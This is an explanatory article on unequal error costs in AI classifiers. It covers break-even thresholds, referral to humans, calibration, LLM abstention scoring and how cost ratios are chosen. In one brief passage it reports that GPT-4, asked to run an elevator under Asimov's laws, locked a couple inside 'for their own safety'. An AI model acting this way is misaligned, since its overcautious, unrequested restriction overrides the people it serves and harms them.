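# Unequal error costs and how AI classifiers should break ties when unsure

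## What are unequal error costs, and what is a tie-breaking rule?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as scans into "tumour" or "no tumour", or posts into "remove" or "leave up". With two categories, it can make two kinds of error, and these rarely do equal harm. A doctor who overlooks a cancer may lose the patient, while a doctor who suspects one that isn't there orders another test. Ling and Sheng (2008) give this example in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, along with one from airport security, where searching an innocent passenger does far less harm than letting a bomb onto the plane. They also point out that most classification algorithms ignore this difference. Such algorithms minimise the total number of errors, so they pick whichever category is more likely, which amounts to a cut-off of 50 percent.

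*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard remedy, which is to choose the category with the lowest expected cost. This is the sum of each possible mistake's cost multiplied by its probability. A classifier that follows this rule leans toward the less harmful action when it is unsure. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now do much of this classification, and their operators often try to get the same behavior by writing an instruction in English instead of setting a number in code.

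### The running example

Suppose a screening classifier reads items (posts, messages or files) and flags or allows each one. Flagging a harmless item is a false positive, or false alarm, and costs 1. Allowing a harmful item is a false negative, or miss, and costs 20. The cost ratio, which is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, is 20. Correct verdicts cost nothing. The classifier can also refer an item to a human, which costs 0.5 whether or not the item is harmful. Only the proportions between these costs matter.

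### Scores, calibration, sensitivity and criterion

Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1, which their users read as a probability of harm, and then compare it with a threshold. If the classifier is an LLM, the score may be the probability it assigns to the answer "flag" or a confidence figure it writes when asked.

A score is calibrated when it matches observed frequencies, so that about 30 percent of the items scored at 30 percent turn out to be harmful. Many scores are not calibrated. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, audited a cheap commercial decision model on 142,658 online comments, each with a record of the share of human raters who had called it toxic. Where the model put the probability of toxicity at 0.97, on average only 49 percent of raters had called the comment toxic. Even careful cost calculations give unreliable results when they use scores this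 inaccurate.

Even with perfect calibration, two further properties need separating. Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use to study human judgement, calls them sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity is how well a judge separates the two classes. (In medicine the same word means the share of true cases caught, which is something else.) The criterion is how much evidence the judge demands before giving one of the two verdicts, here "flag". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas, where H is the share of harmful items flagged, FA is the share of harmless items flagged, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1:

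d′ = z(H) − z(FA)  (sensitivity)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]  (criterion; positive means reluctant to flag)

The table applies them to 1,000 invented items, 100 of which are harmful. The top three rows show the same model at three thresholds.

| Classifier | Harmful: flagged / missed | Harmless: false alarms / allowed | Accuracy | d′ | c | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 84 / 16 | 144 / 756 | 84.0% | 2.0 | 0.0 | 464 |
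| Leaning to flag | 93 / 7 | 270 / 630 | 72.3% | 2.0 | −0.5 | 410 |
| Leaning to allow | 50 / 50 | 21 / 879 | 92.9% | 2.0 | +1.0 | 1,021 |
| Sharper model, even-handed | 93 / 7 | 60 / 840 | 93.3% | 3.0 | 0.0 | 200 |

Leaning to flag produces 277 mistakes, compared with 71 for leaning to allow, but its total error cost is less than half as high. Accuracy is a bad guide here because the sharper model and the allow-leaning one are within half a percentage point in accuracy but differ fivefold in error cost. Reducing both kinds of mistake requires greater sensitivity, since moving the criterion only trades one kind for the other.

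Real models differ in which error they make more often. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave several LLMs the same flag-or-allow task on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, flagged 85 percent of the harmless items and missed 8 percent of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B, of similar size, flagged 10 percent of the harmless items and missed 54 percent of the harmful ones.

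Dong and colleagues describe a purer case, from a test of whether a model should call a software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, and Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The models separate the two kinds of example about equally well, but Gemma needs to call the tool more often and Phi less often, which the accuracy figures don't show. Model size doesn't determine the criterion either. In the same group's diagnostic test, two releases of one 24-billion-parameter Mistral model differed in direction, with one leaning toward acting and the other toward not acting.

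A badly placed criterion is fairly easy to move. Poor sensitivity is a more serious problem, and sensitivity can even fall below chance. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked open-weight models whether a human or an AI had written German texts, and found that the answers often ranked the texts backwards, which no change of threshold can fix. A bias toward answering "human" could not cause the reversal, because a bias shifts the criterion equally for all texts.

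These properties are easy to confuse when measuring them. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) notes that the most common measure of calibration mixes a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity) with its tendency to respond confidently or cautiously (criterion). In Cacioli's experiments on three LLMs, changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, changed both sensitivity and criterion, so a setting that seems to control only caution may also affect sensitivity.

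Improving calibration can also leave every verdict unchanged. Hu corrected the overconfidence of six general-purpose models by dividing the log-odds of each model's scores by a single constant, which cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. No verdict changed, because the threshold was 0.5 and the correction leaves a score of 0.5 where it is. With unequal costs, the same kind of correction can change verdicts. The break-even threshold in the running example, the probability at which flagging and allowing cost the same, is 1/21, a little under 5 percent. Hu's constant for OLMo was 2.7, and dividing the log-odds by it turns a raw score of 0.01 into about 0.15. The same item would be allowed before the correction and flagged after it. A designer who strongly favors one action therefore depends on calibration far more than one who picks the likelier label.

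### Three sources of doubt

Suppose the classifier gives an item a score of 0.3. The right response depends on the source of the doubt, which the score alone does not show.

A classifier may be unsure because the input is noisy or incomplete, or because the model lacks knowledge that another judge has. Machine-learning researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reviews the distinction. The usual example of aleatoric uncertainty is a fair coin flip, which no extra context or training data would let a model predict with better than 50 percent accuracy (*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, 2026). Slang that is new to the model creates epistemic uncertainty, which more training data, a few examples in the prompt, or a reviewer who knows the slang would resolve.

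Noise in the input needs a finer cut, because sometimes the missing piece is there for the asking. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, split a model's expected loss into a part that clarifying the input would remove, a part that a better model would remove, and a remainder that neither can touch. Here is an invented example. A message reads "take him out tonight". One sender in five means violence, and nine in ten of those messages are real threats, the rest being jokes. The other senders mean dinner. The true probability of harm is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, but the model outputs 0.5. Under squared-error loss, the expected loss is 0.25, and it divides as follows:

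- 0.13 would vanish if the sender explained what they meant, so the sensible response is to ask.
- 0.10 comes from the gap between 0.5 and 0.18, so the response is to improve the model.
- 0.02 remains even after clarification with a perfect model, because some threats are jokes. The only way for the classifier to avoid this part is to decline to decide.

The split can be estimated in practice, but with limited accuracy. Vashurin and colleagues mixed 1,000 intact questions with 1,000 damaged versions of them and tested how well each part of the estimated uncertainty identified the damaged ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the clarification part scored 0.78 with one small model, while the other two parts scored about 0.53. On questions that were ambiguous to begin with, the clarification part scored only 0.66.

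The remaining source of doubt is the rule itself, which may not settle which label applies even for a reader with the whole item and all relevant knowledge. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in LLM agents, argues that doubt about which task the user has in mind is neither strictly aleatoric nor strictly epistemic, and a vague labelling rule creates the same kind of doubt. *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small content-labelling model, contrasts a ban on "offensive content about protected groups" with a ban on calls for violence that defines violence and lists the groups. Under the vague wording, a model can label content using general cultural associations about what seems offensive, without following the written rule.

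Unclear cases can be common in content moderation. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, Reddit researchers O'Herlihy and Català (2026) had an LLM audit 26,902 moderation decisions that another model had made on Reddit content. The auditor classified 18.3 percent as ambiguous, meaning that the rules could also support the opposite decision. For 37,286 decisions from a single forum, the researchers then varied only how much of the forum's rules the auditor saw. The ambiguous share was 18.2 percent with headings alone, 8.8 percent with short descriptions, and 7.4 percent with the full text, including exceptions and worked examples. These percentages are rough because the auditor is itself an LLM and was checked against human judgement on only 30 cases. The drop is more reliable because the content and the auditor stayed the same throughout.

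Doubt about what the rule means also undermines the comparison of error costs, because a "miss" presupposes that the item really was harmful. Yadav stresses that when raters split evenly over a sarcastic comment, the split reflects a dispute about values, and that treating it as a 50 percent chance of error is a modelling choice. A classifier that flags such items "to be safe" applies the widest reading of a vague rule, which no one has decided on. It is better to rewrite the rule or send the item to someone with the authority to say what the rule means.

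### What a tie-breaking rule is

A tie-breaking rule specifies in advance which action to take when the evidence does not settle the case. The designer chooses this action, called the safe default, because its mistakes do less harm. "When in doubt, flag" is a tie-breaking rule, though an incomplete one.

The rule doesn't define doubt. If doubt means an exact tie, the rule almost never applies, because a score with many decimal places practically never lands exactly on the threshold. Exact ties do occur on coarse scales. Dong and colleagues wrote questions about whether to use a tool, with a whole-number score from −3 to +3 for how much closer the tool brings things to normal. For example, a strong dehumidifier might score zero if it would leave a slightly damp room slightly too dry. The correct answer at zero is no, according to their answer key, but the models accepted such actions about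 as often as helpful ones. In effect, the models had an undeclared default of acting. That default may be narrow, since all the zero-score questions involved overshoots of this kind and the models did hold back when the room was already normal.

Defining doubt as anything short of certainty is no better, because nearly every item would then count as doubtful and the classifier would flag nearly everything. If 10 of 1,000 items are harmful, flagging every item has a total error cost of 990 in the running example, compared with 200 for allowing every item.

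So "when in doubt" has to refer to a specific range of probabilities. In the running example, the range runs from the break-even threshold, just under 5 percent, to 50 percent, above which even a classifier that ignored costs would flag the item. The rule changes the verdict only within this range, where items are more likely harmless than harmful. Anyone who adopts it should expect most of the extra flags to be false alarms, which the cost ratio treats as acceptable because missing a harmful item is much worse.

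### The safe default depends on the task

Restrictive actions such as flagging, refusing or blocking can seem cautious and still cause harm, so they are not always the safe default. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They asked GPT-4 to run an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. A passenger told the model that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple later asked for the lobby, the model shut the doors and locked them in for their own safety, which was itself a harm.

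Law often deliberately resolves doubt in favour of the individual. He et al. cite the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which lets American courts strike down a criminal law that is too unclear to guide behaviour. Reddit's rules similarly favour leaving posts up. O'Herlihy and Català explain that a moderator needs a specific rule to remove a post, but can approve one as long as it breaks no rule.

In the running example, "flag" is the safe default only because a false alarm costs 1. If a flag permanently deleted the item or reported its author to the police, a false alarm might cost more than a miss, and the default would then switch to "allow". People have to set these costs, and they often disagree.

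### Where the rule can live

A designer can build the lean into a system in four places:

- **An external threshold:** ordinary code outside the model compares the score with a cut-off and flags whatever exceeds it.
- **The training:** the developer makes misses count for more while the model learns, for instance by giving harmful examples extra weight, and the finished model leans without further prompting.
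- **An abstain option:** the classifier gets a third action, such as the referral that costs 0.5, for items on which either verdict would be too risky.
- **An instruction in the prompt:** the operator tells an LLM in words which mistake is worse or what to do when in doubt, and the model has to turn those words into a criterion by itself.

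## How sure must a classifier be before it takes the riskier action?

Wherever a designer builds in a preference for one error over the other, it amounts to a cut-off on the probability of harm. The error costs determine where that cut-off belongs, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it.

### The break-even threshold

Elkan starts from a cost matrix, a table with one row for each verdict and one column for each true state. For the screening classifier it looks like this:

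| | Item is harmful | Item is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0 | 1 |
| Allow | 20 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that an item is harmful. Flagging costs 1 if the item turns out harmless, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Allowing costs 20 if the item turns out harmful, so its expected cost is 20p. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

1 − p < 20p, that is, when p > 1/21 ≈ 4.8%.

At exactly 1/21, both actions have an expected cost of 20/21, or about 0.95, and either is optimal.

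If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, a classifier should flag an item with a 10 percent probability of harm, even though nine such items in ten are harmless. Over 100 of these items, flagging produces on average 90 false alarms at a total cost of 90, while allowing them produces 10 misses at a total cost of 200. Elkan notes that, by the same logic, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

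Allowing is the riskier action here because its mistakes do more harm. The classifier should allow an item only when it is more than 20/21 (about 95.2 percent) sure that the item is harmless.

If correct verdicts have no cost, the threshold depends only on the cost ratio r and equals 1/(1 + r). A ratio of 1 gives a threshold of 50 percent, a ratio of 4 gives 20 percent, and a ratio of 99 gives 1 percent. If one person puts the ratio at 10 and another at 40, their thresholds are 9.1 and 2.4 percent, so they agree about the item at 10 percent and disagree only about items between the two thresholds.

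Correct verdicts are not always free, though. Lecture slides from a statistics group in Munich, SLDS LMU's *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derive the full version of Elkan's formula:

p* = (C_FP − C_TN) / [(C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP)]

Here C_FP is the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of a miss, C_TN the cost of correctly allowing an item and C_TP the cost of correctly flagging one. Suppose every flag, right or wrong, takes up someone's time at a cost of 0.3. A correct flag then costs 0.3 and a false alarm 1.3, and the threshold rises from 4.8 percent to 1.3/21, or 6.2 percent.

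### What makes a cost matrix reasonable

The formula works only if each mistake costs more than the correct verdict on the same item (C_FP > C_TN and C_FN > C_TP). Elkan calls these the "reasonableness" conditions. If only the first fails, flagging a harmless item costs no more than allowing it, and the best policy is to flag everything, whatever the scores. If only the second fails, the best policy is to allow everything. Elkan leaves the case where both fail as an exercise. If every mistake costs strictly less than the correct verdict, the inequality reverses and the best policy is to flag the items *least* likely to be harmful, which probably means that two entries in the table are swapped.

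A matrix can also meet both conditions and still be incoherent. Elkan's example is the German credit dataset, a public collection of loan applicants that comes with its own costs: 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for the other two outcomes. Refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is, so the two refusal costs should be equal. They differ because the 1 is forgone profit, unlike the 5, which is money actually lost.

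To show the inconsistency, Elkan compares two sets of four customers. In the first, each of the four outcomes occurs once, so the bank gains 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, for a net loss of 4. In the second, all four customers borrow and repay, so the bank gains 4. The true difference is 8, but the difference calculated from the matrix is 6.

This error does not affect the lending decisions. A coherent matrix would have 0 for both refusals, 5 for the bad loan and −1 for the good one. Under either matrix, the bank should refuse anyone whose probability of default exceeds 1/6, because the formula uses only differences within a column, and those are the same in both. The error does distort the totals, and it can distort decisions once a designer adds a third action, because the cost of that action must be measured from the same baseline as the others.

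### Adding referral as a third action

For the screening classifier, the third action is referral to a human at a cost of 0.5. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the classic rule for a classifier that may decline to decide. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states the rule for any number of categories: the classifier finds the verdict with the lowest expected cost and declines if declining would cost less. If the two costs are equal, either choice is optimal.

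Referral has a lower expected cost than allowing when 20p > 0.5, so when p is above 2.5 percent. It has a lower expected cost than flagging when 1 − p > 0.5, so when p is below 50 percent. The classifier should therefore allow items below 2.5 percent, flag items above 50 percent, and refer everything in between. The break-even threshold between allowing and flagging falls inside the referral range, so it no longer affects the decision. With only two actions, the classifier should have flagged the item at 10 percent, at an expected cost of 0.9. Now it should refer that item to a human, at a cost of 0.5.

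Chow's own rule treats both kinds of error as equally costly. In the version that *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives for two categories, an error costs 1, declining costs c, and the classifier declines when the probability lies between c and 1 − c. A cost of 0.2 thus gives a symmetric band from 20 to 80 percent. Bao-Gang Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, extends the rule to unequal costs. With C_R for the cost of referral, the classifier should refer when

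C_R / C_FN < p < 1 − C_R / C_FP.

Each end of the band depends on only one of the two error costs. If a miss cost 200 instead of 20, the lower end would drop from 2.5 to 0.25 percent. The upper end would stay at 50 percent, because there the classifier is choosing between referring and flagging, and neither can produce a miss if the human is reliable.

The band narrows as referral gets more expensive:

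| Cost of referral | Referral band |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5% to 90% |
| 0.50 | 2.5% to 50% |
| 0.80 | 4.0% to 20% |
| 0.90 | 4.5% to 10% |
| 0.95 | 4.75% to 5% |
| 20/21 (about 0.952) or more | none |

The range of probabilities where referral is the best choice vanishes when the cost of referral, C_R, reaches C_FN × C_FP / (C_FN + C_FP), which is 20/21 here. This is the expected cost of a verdict at the break-even threshold, where that cost is highest, so a human whose review costs more is never worth consulting. Chow assumed only that declining costs more than a correct verdict and less than a mistake. A referral cost of 0.97 would satisfy that assumption, but Bao-Gang Hu's stricter condition correctly rules it out.

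Human reviewers also make mistakes, which add to the cost of referral. Bao-Gang Hu's general rule accounts for this by letting the cost of declining depend on the true category. Suppose the reviewer misses one harmful item in 20. Referring a harmful item then costs 0.5 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.5, while referring a harmless one still costs 0.5. The band of probabilities in which referral is the best choice shrinks to between 2.6 and 25 percent. So even when reviewers are fairly reliable, it can be better to flag many of the more suspicious items outright than to refer them.

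### The same rule for language models that may abstain

Researchers who test LLMs on factual questions usually work with points instead of costs. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses L, and "I don't know" earns 0. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, derive the threshold for this scoring. If the model's probability of being right is c, answering has an expected score of c − (1 − c)L, which is positive when

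c > L / (1 + L).

This is equivalent to the break-even threshold, with L as the cost ratio, because a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses L compared with abstaining. With L = 20, the model should answer only if it is more than 95.2 percent sure, just as the screening classifier should allow an item only if it is more than 95.2 percent sure that the item is harmless. People who move between the two fields can be confused because a screener's threshold applies to the probability of harm and a question-answerer's applies to the probability of being right, so more caution means a lower threshold for the screener and a higher one for the question-answerer.

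Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose putting the threshold into the question itself. Their instruction begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and goes on to give the scoring: t/(1 − t) points off for a mistake, 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know". Substituting this penalty for L shows that the two forms are equivalent:

L / (1 + L) = [t / (1 − t)] ÷ [1 / (1 − t)] = t.

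Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 thus correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 0.67.) A threshold of 0 means no penalty, which is how most benchmarks score models. Under that scoring, a guess can raise the score but never lower it, so a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining.

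The same group later described the rule in terms of a reward. In Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns t. They prefer this form because the incentive is easier to understand: if abstaining earns 75 percent credit, guessing pays only above 75 percent confidence. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns it back into the penalty form. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use yet another version, in which a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. For a threshold of 75 percent, the three versions are:

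| Scoring | Right | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Terven and colleagues | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

All three scoring rules lead to the same decision on any one question, since they differ only by a shift and a change of scale. They can still rank models differently when a researcher averages over several thresholds. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points under the penalty scoring but 0.9 under Terven and colleagues' scoring, so the strictest thresholds count for far more in an average of penalty scores.

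The formula also changes if abstaining is penalized. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each question its own error cost L and applies a penalty C when the model refuses a question it could have answered, which lowers the threshold to (L − C)/(1 + L). With L = 20 and the paper's main setting of C = 2, the model should answer when it is more than 86 percent sure, instead of 95 percent.

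None of these schemes makes a model's confidence more accurate. Terven and colleagues note that their scoring rule creates an incentive but does not ensure that the model estimates its probability of success correctly. If a model is right 70 percent of the time when it reports 96 percent confidence, it will follow the formula and answer at L = 20, losing an average of 5.3 points per question.

### When only a range of probability is known

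Sometimes the classifier has a range of probabilities instead of a single one, perhaps because two detectors disagree or because the items are of a new kind with no track record. This doesn't matter if the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* makes the same point about Chow's rule, noting that a classifier with a cut-off at 80 percent needs to determine only whether the probability is above 80 percent, not by how much. In the running example without referral, an item with a probability between 6 and 40 percent should be flagged under any sensible rule.

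A range from 1 to 7 percent is harder because it includes probabilities on both sides of the 4.8 percent break-even threshold. Two well-known rules for such cases give opposite answers. One chooses the action with the lowest worst-case expected cost. The other chooses the action with the lowest worst-case regret, where regret is how much an action's expected cost exceeds that of the best action at the same probability.

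| | Flag | Allow | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost if the probability is 1% | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Expected cost if the probability is 7% | 0.93 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| Worst expected cost | 0.99 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| Worst regret, choosing between flag and allow | 0.79 | 0.47 | – |
| Worst regret, with referral available | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

With only two actions, minimising the worst expected cost means flagging, because its worst expected cost is 0.99, compared with 1.40 for allowing. Minimising the worst regret, which is the extra expected cost of not choosing the better action, means allowing. If the probability were 1 percent, flagging would cost 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79 more than allowing. If it were 7 percent, allowing would cost 1.40 − 0.93 = 0.47 more than flagging.

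The regret rule can be applied by comparing the midpoint of the probability range with the threshold. The regret of a wrong verdict is 21 times the distance between the probability and the threshold. Wang and colleagues derive the matching formula for question-answering, (1 + L) times the distance. The larger regret is therefore at whichever end of the range is further from the threshold, and the midpoint shows which end that is. Here the midpoint is 4 percent, below the 4.8 percent threshold, so the rule favours allowing.

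The case for minimising the worst cost is strongest when one unknown affects many items. Suppose 10,000 messages contain the same new slang term, and either 1 percent or 7 percent of such messages are harmful. If allowing a harmful message costs 20 and flagging a harmless one costs 1, allowing them all costs 2,000 or 14,000, and flagging them all costs 9,900 or 9,300. An operator who could not tolerate a cost of 14,000 has good reason to flag them. So does an operator facing opponents who choose what to send, because people who know where a filter is uncertain will send more harmful material of that kind, which pushes the true rate toward the top of the range.

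But in the example, flagging wastes 7,900 if the true rate is 1 percent and saves only 4,700 if it is 7 percent. The rule also makes ignorance a reason to flag, because any range that starts at zero and extends past 5 percent leads to a flag, however little reason there is to believe the upper figure.

Regret avoids this bias because it includes the waste from needless flags as well as the harm from misses. It suits someone who has no reason to favour either end of the range and expects others to judge the decision with hindsight. However, the choice between two actions can depend on a third that nobody takes, which is hard to defend. The last row of the table shows an example. Once referral is available, the worst regret of allowing rises from 0.47 to 0.90, because at 7 percent the best alternative is now referral at 0.50 instead of flagging at 0.93. Flagging then looks better than allowing,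 although neither action has changed. If the referral queue fills up and the option disappears, the preference switches back.

Expected cost is linear in p, so anyone who can assign probabilities across the range of possible values needs only the average to choose an action. If the average is 4 percent, allowing has an expected cost of 0.80 and flagging has one of 0.96, however wide the range is. Choosing the action with the lower expected cost gives the lowest total cost over many independent items, provided the estimates are right on average.

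The width of the range still matters for deciding whether to investigate further. If 1 and 7 percent are equally likely, a test that revealed the correct figure would let the classifier allow the item at 1 percent and flag it at 7 percent, at an average cost of (0.20 + 0.93)/2 = 0.565. Allowing the item without the test has an average cost of 0.80, so the test is worth up to about 0.24 per item.

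A best estimate may be wrong in a consistent direction. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes separate cut-offs for different classes. Elkan discusses a common example, the naive Bayes classifier, which treats each feature of an input as independent evidence. Its probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1, but it usually ranks examples correctly, so Elkan recommends finding the cut-off by experiment instead of applying the theoretical one to the raw scores.

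The best estimate seems the right default for routine screening when someone has checked the scores against outcomes. The worst-cost rule makes more sense for adversaries and for shared unknowns that could cause intolerable losses. The regret rule is harder to recommend unless the set of actions is fixed. In the example, the disagreement matters only when the classifier can't refer the item to a human. If a human can review it at a cost of 0.5, the worst-cost and regret rules both favour referral, and so does a best estimate of 4 percent.

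### Counting the asymmetry twice

A threshold of 1/21 already accounts for wrongly allowing an item being 20 times as costly as wrongly flagging one. An operator who sets this threshold and then adds an instruction to "err on the safe side" counts that difference twice. For an item with a 3 percent chance of warranting a flag, the expected cost is 0.97 for flagging and 0.60 for allowing, so the classifier should allow it. Flagging it out of extra caution would add 0.37 to the expected cost.

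It is easy to apply the cost ratio twice when different people set up different parts of a system. Suppose an operator tells an LLM that misses are 20 times worse than false alarms and asks it for a probability of harm, which ordinary code then compares with 1/21. The model should ignore the ratio when estimating the probability. If it multiplies the odds of harm by 20 instead, it reports a 1 percent chance of harm as 17 percent, and the code flags the item. The system now flags everything with more than a 1/401 (about 0.25 percent) chance of being harmful, as if misses were 400 times worse than false alarms. A developer can cause the same error by giving harmful examples 20 times the weight in training and then keeping the threshold at 1/21.

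Operators can make a similar error when an estimate is a range. An operator who treats "1 to 7 percent" as 7 percent because misses are worse, and then compares it with the threshold of 1/21, has counted the harm of a miss twice, in both the estimate and the threshold. Using 7 percent because adversaries are likely to exploit the uncertainty avoids this error, since that reason concerns how many items are harmful.

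There can be good reasons to flag more cases than the formula recommends, but each should be handled by correcting the number it affects. If misses do more damage than the operator first thought, the cost ratio should go up. If the scores run too low, they should be recalibrated. The rule "when in doubt, flag" is still useful where there is no numerical threshold, because nothing else then accounts for the difference in costs. Where there is a threshold, the rule has no legitimate use, because the threshold already defines how much doubt is enough to flag. Likewise, a model instructed to answer only above 90 percent confidence does not also need an instruction to prefer "I don't know" when unsure.

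## Who sets the cost ratio, and what does too much caution cost?

The cost ratio of 20 in the running example is an assumption, and the 4.8 percent threshold is only as good as that assumption. No dataset contains the right value, because the ratio expresses how much worse one harm is than another. Someone can state the ratio outright, work it out from a trade they would accept, or estimate it from many comparisons between specific errors.

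### Stating a ratio outright

The best-known stated ratio comes from criminal law. William Blackstone, an English jurist, wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the break-even formula puts the standard of proof at 10/11, or about 91 percent. Benjamin Franklin preferred a hundred to one, which raises the standard to about 99 percent. Civil courts in England and America generally find for whichever side is more likely to be right, as if the ratio were 1.

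Blackstone's sentence can also be read as a target for the number of errors, with ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. The two readings can lead to very different results. If, on the evidence, half of all defendants were 99 percent likely to be guilty and the other half 1 percent likely, a court with a 91 percent standard would convict as many innocent people as it acquitted guilty ones, even though it weighed a wrongful conviction ten times as heavily as a wrongful acquittal. A designer who receives a policy such as "twenty false alarms for every miss" should find out whether its author meant a ratio of costs or a ratio of error counts, since only a ratio of costs fixes the threshold.

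### Reading the ratio off an acceptable trade

Few doctors could say how many times worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy. Many could say how many biopsies they would perform to find one more cancer. Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, builds on answers of this kind. A doctor who would perform up to ten biopsies to find one cancer accepts nine needless ones, so the threshold is 10 percent and the cost ratio is 9. The method then gives a test a net benefit:

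net benefit = true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)

Here t is the threshold. When t is 10 percent, each false alarm cancels one ninth of a correctly detected case. Doctors disagree about t, so analysts plot the net benefit over a range of thresholds and compare it with the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one (which is always zero).

The same calculation works for the screening classifier. Of 1,000 items, 100 of them harmful, the even-handed setting caught 84 with 144 false alarms, and the setting that leaned toward flagging caught 93 with 270. Their net benefits, in harmful items caught, are:

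| Cost ratio | Flag everything | Leaning to flag | Even-handed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 63 | 68 |
| 20 | 55 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| 50 | 82 | 87.6 | 81.1 |

Leaning to flag catches nine more harmful items and adds 126 false alarms, or 14 for each extra catch, so it is the better of the two settings for anyone who puts the ratio above 14. People who disagree over whether the ratio is 18 or 40 would therefore choose the same setting, but people deciding between 9 and 20 would need to settle the question first, because those values fall on either side of 14.

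An operator has to judge the trade-off by the last few harmful items caught rather than by the average. The leaning setting produces about three false alarms per harmful item caught, but catching the last nine items added 14 false alarms each. An operator might accept the average rate without accepting the rate for those last nine.

This way of getting a ratio works best when the same person bears both errors. A patient who might have cancer would be harmed by either a needless biopsy or a missed tumour, so they can reasonably choose their own threshold. In content screening, a false alarm harms the author of a harmless post and a miss harms somebody else, so no one person's preference can settle the ratio.

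### Estimating costs from comparisons

A general-purpose chatbot can make thousands of different errors, and nobody is going to price each one by hand. UtilityBench, which Lei and colleagues released in October 2026, derives the prices from comparisons. It contains 15,000 questions. Half have a verifiable answer and come from 17 existing test sets in medicine, law, coding and other fields. The other half call for a refusal, usually because they leave out necessary information or contradict themselves. Each response has one of four outcomes:

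| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | +1 if right, −L if wrong | −C |
| Question that calls for refusal | −L | +1 |

L is the cost of an error, and it varies from question to question. C is fixed at 2 and represents the follow-up help a user needs after an unnecessary refusal.

To estimate L, they used best-worst scaling, a survey technique in which a judge sees a few items and picks the two extremes. They assembled 18,750 sets of four questions and had language models pick the question where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least, supposing that an ordinary adult relied on it. Two models judged each set, and others joined when the first two disagreed. A Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise preferences into a single scale much as chess ratings do, then gave each question a score η, and

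L = 2 × exp(η − median η).

The error costs range from 0.07 to about 105, with a median of 2 and a mean of 5.1. The cost is 14.56 for a wrong treatment for hand tremors and 0.91 for a wrong answer about the body symmetry of an obscure organism.

As explained earlier, the threshold for answering an answerable question is (L − C)/(1 + L). If L is as high as in the tremor question, the threshold is 81 percent. For the median question, where L and C are both 2, it is zero, so even a wild guess is no worse than a refusal. The only reason to refuse such a question is that it may have no answer, but that can be a strong reason. If a model estimated a 50 percent chance of this, answering would be as good as refusing only if the model were certain of being right when the question did have an answer.

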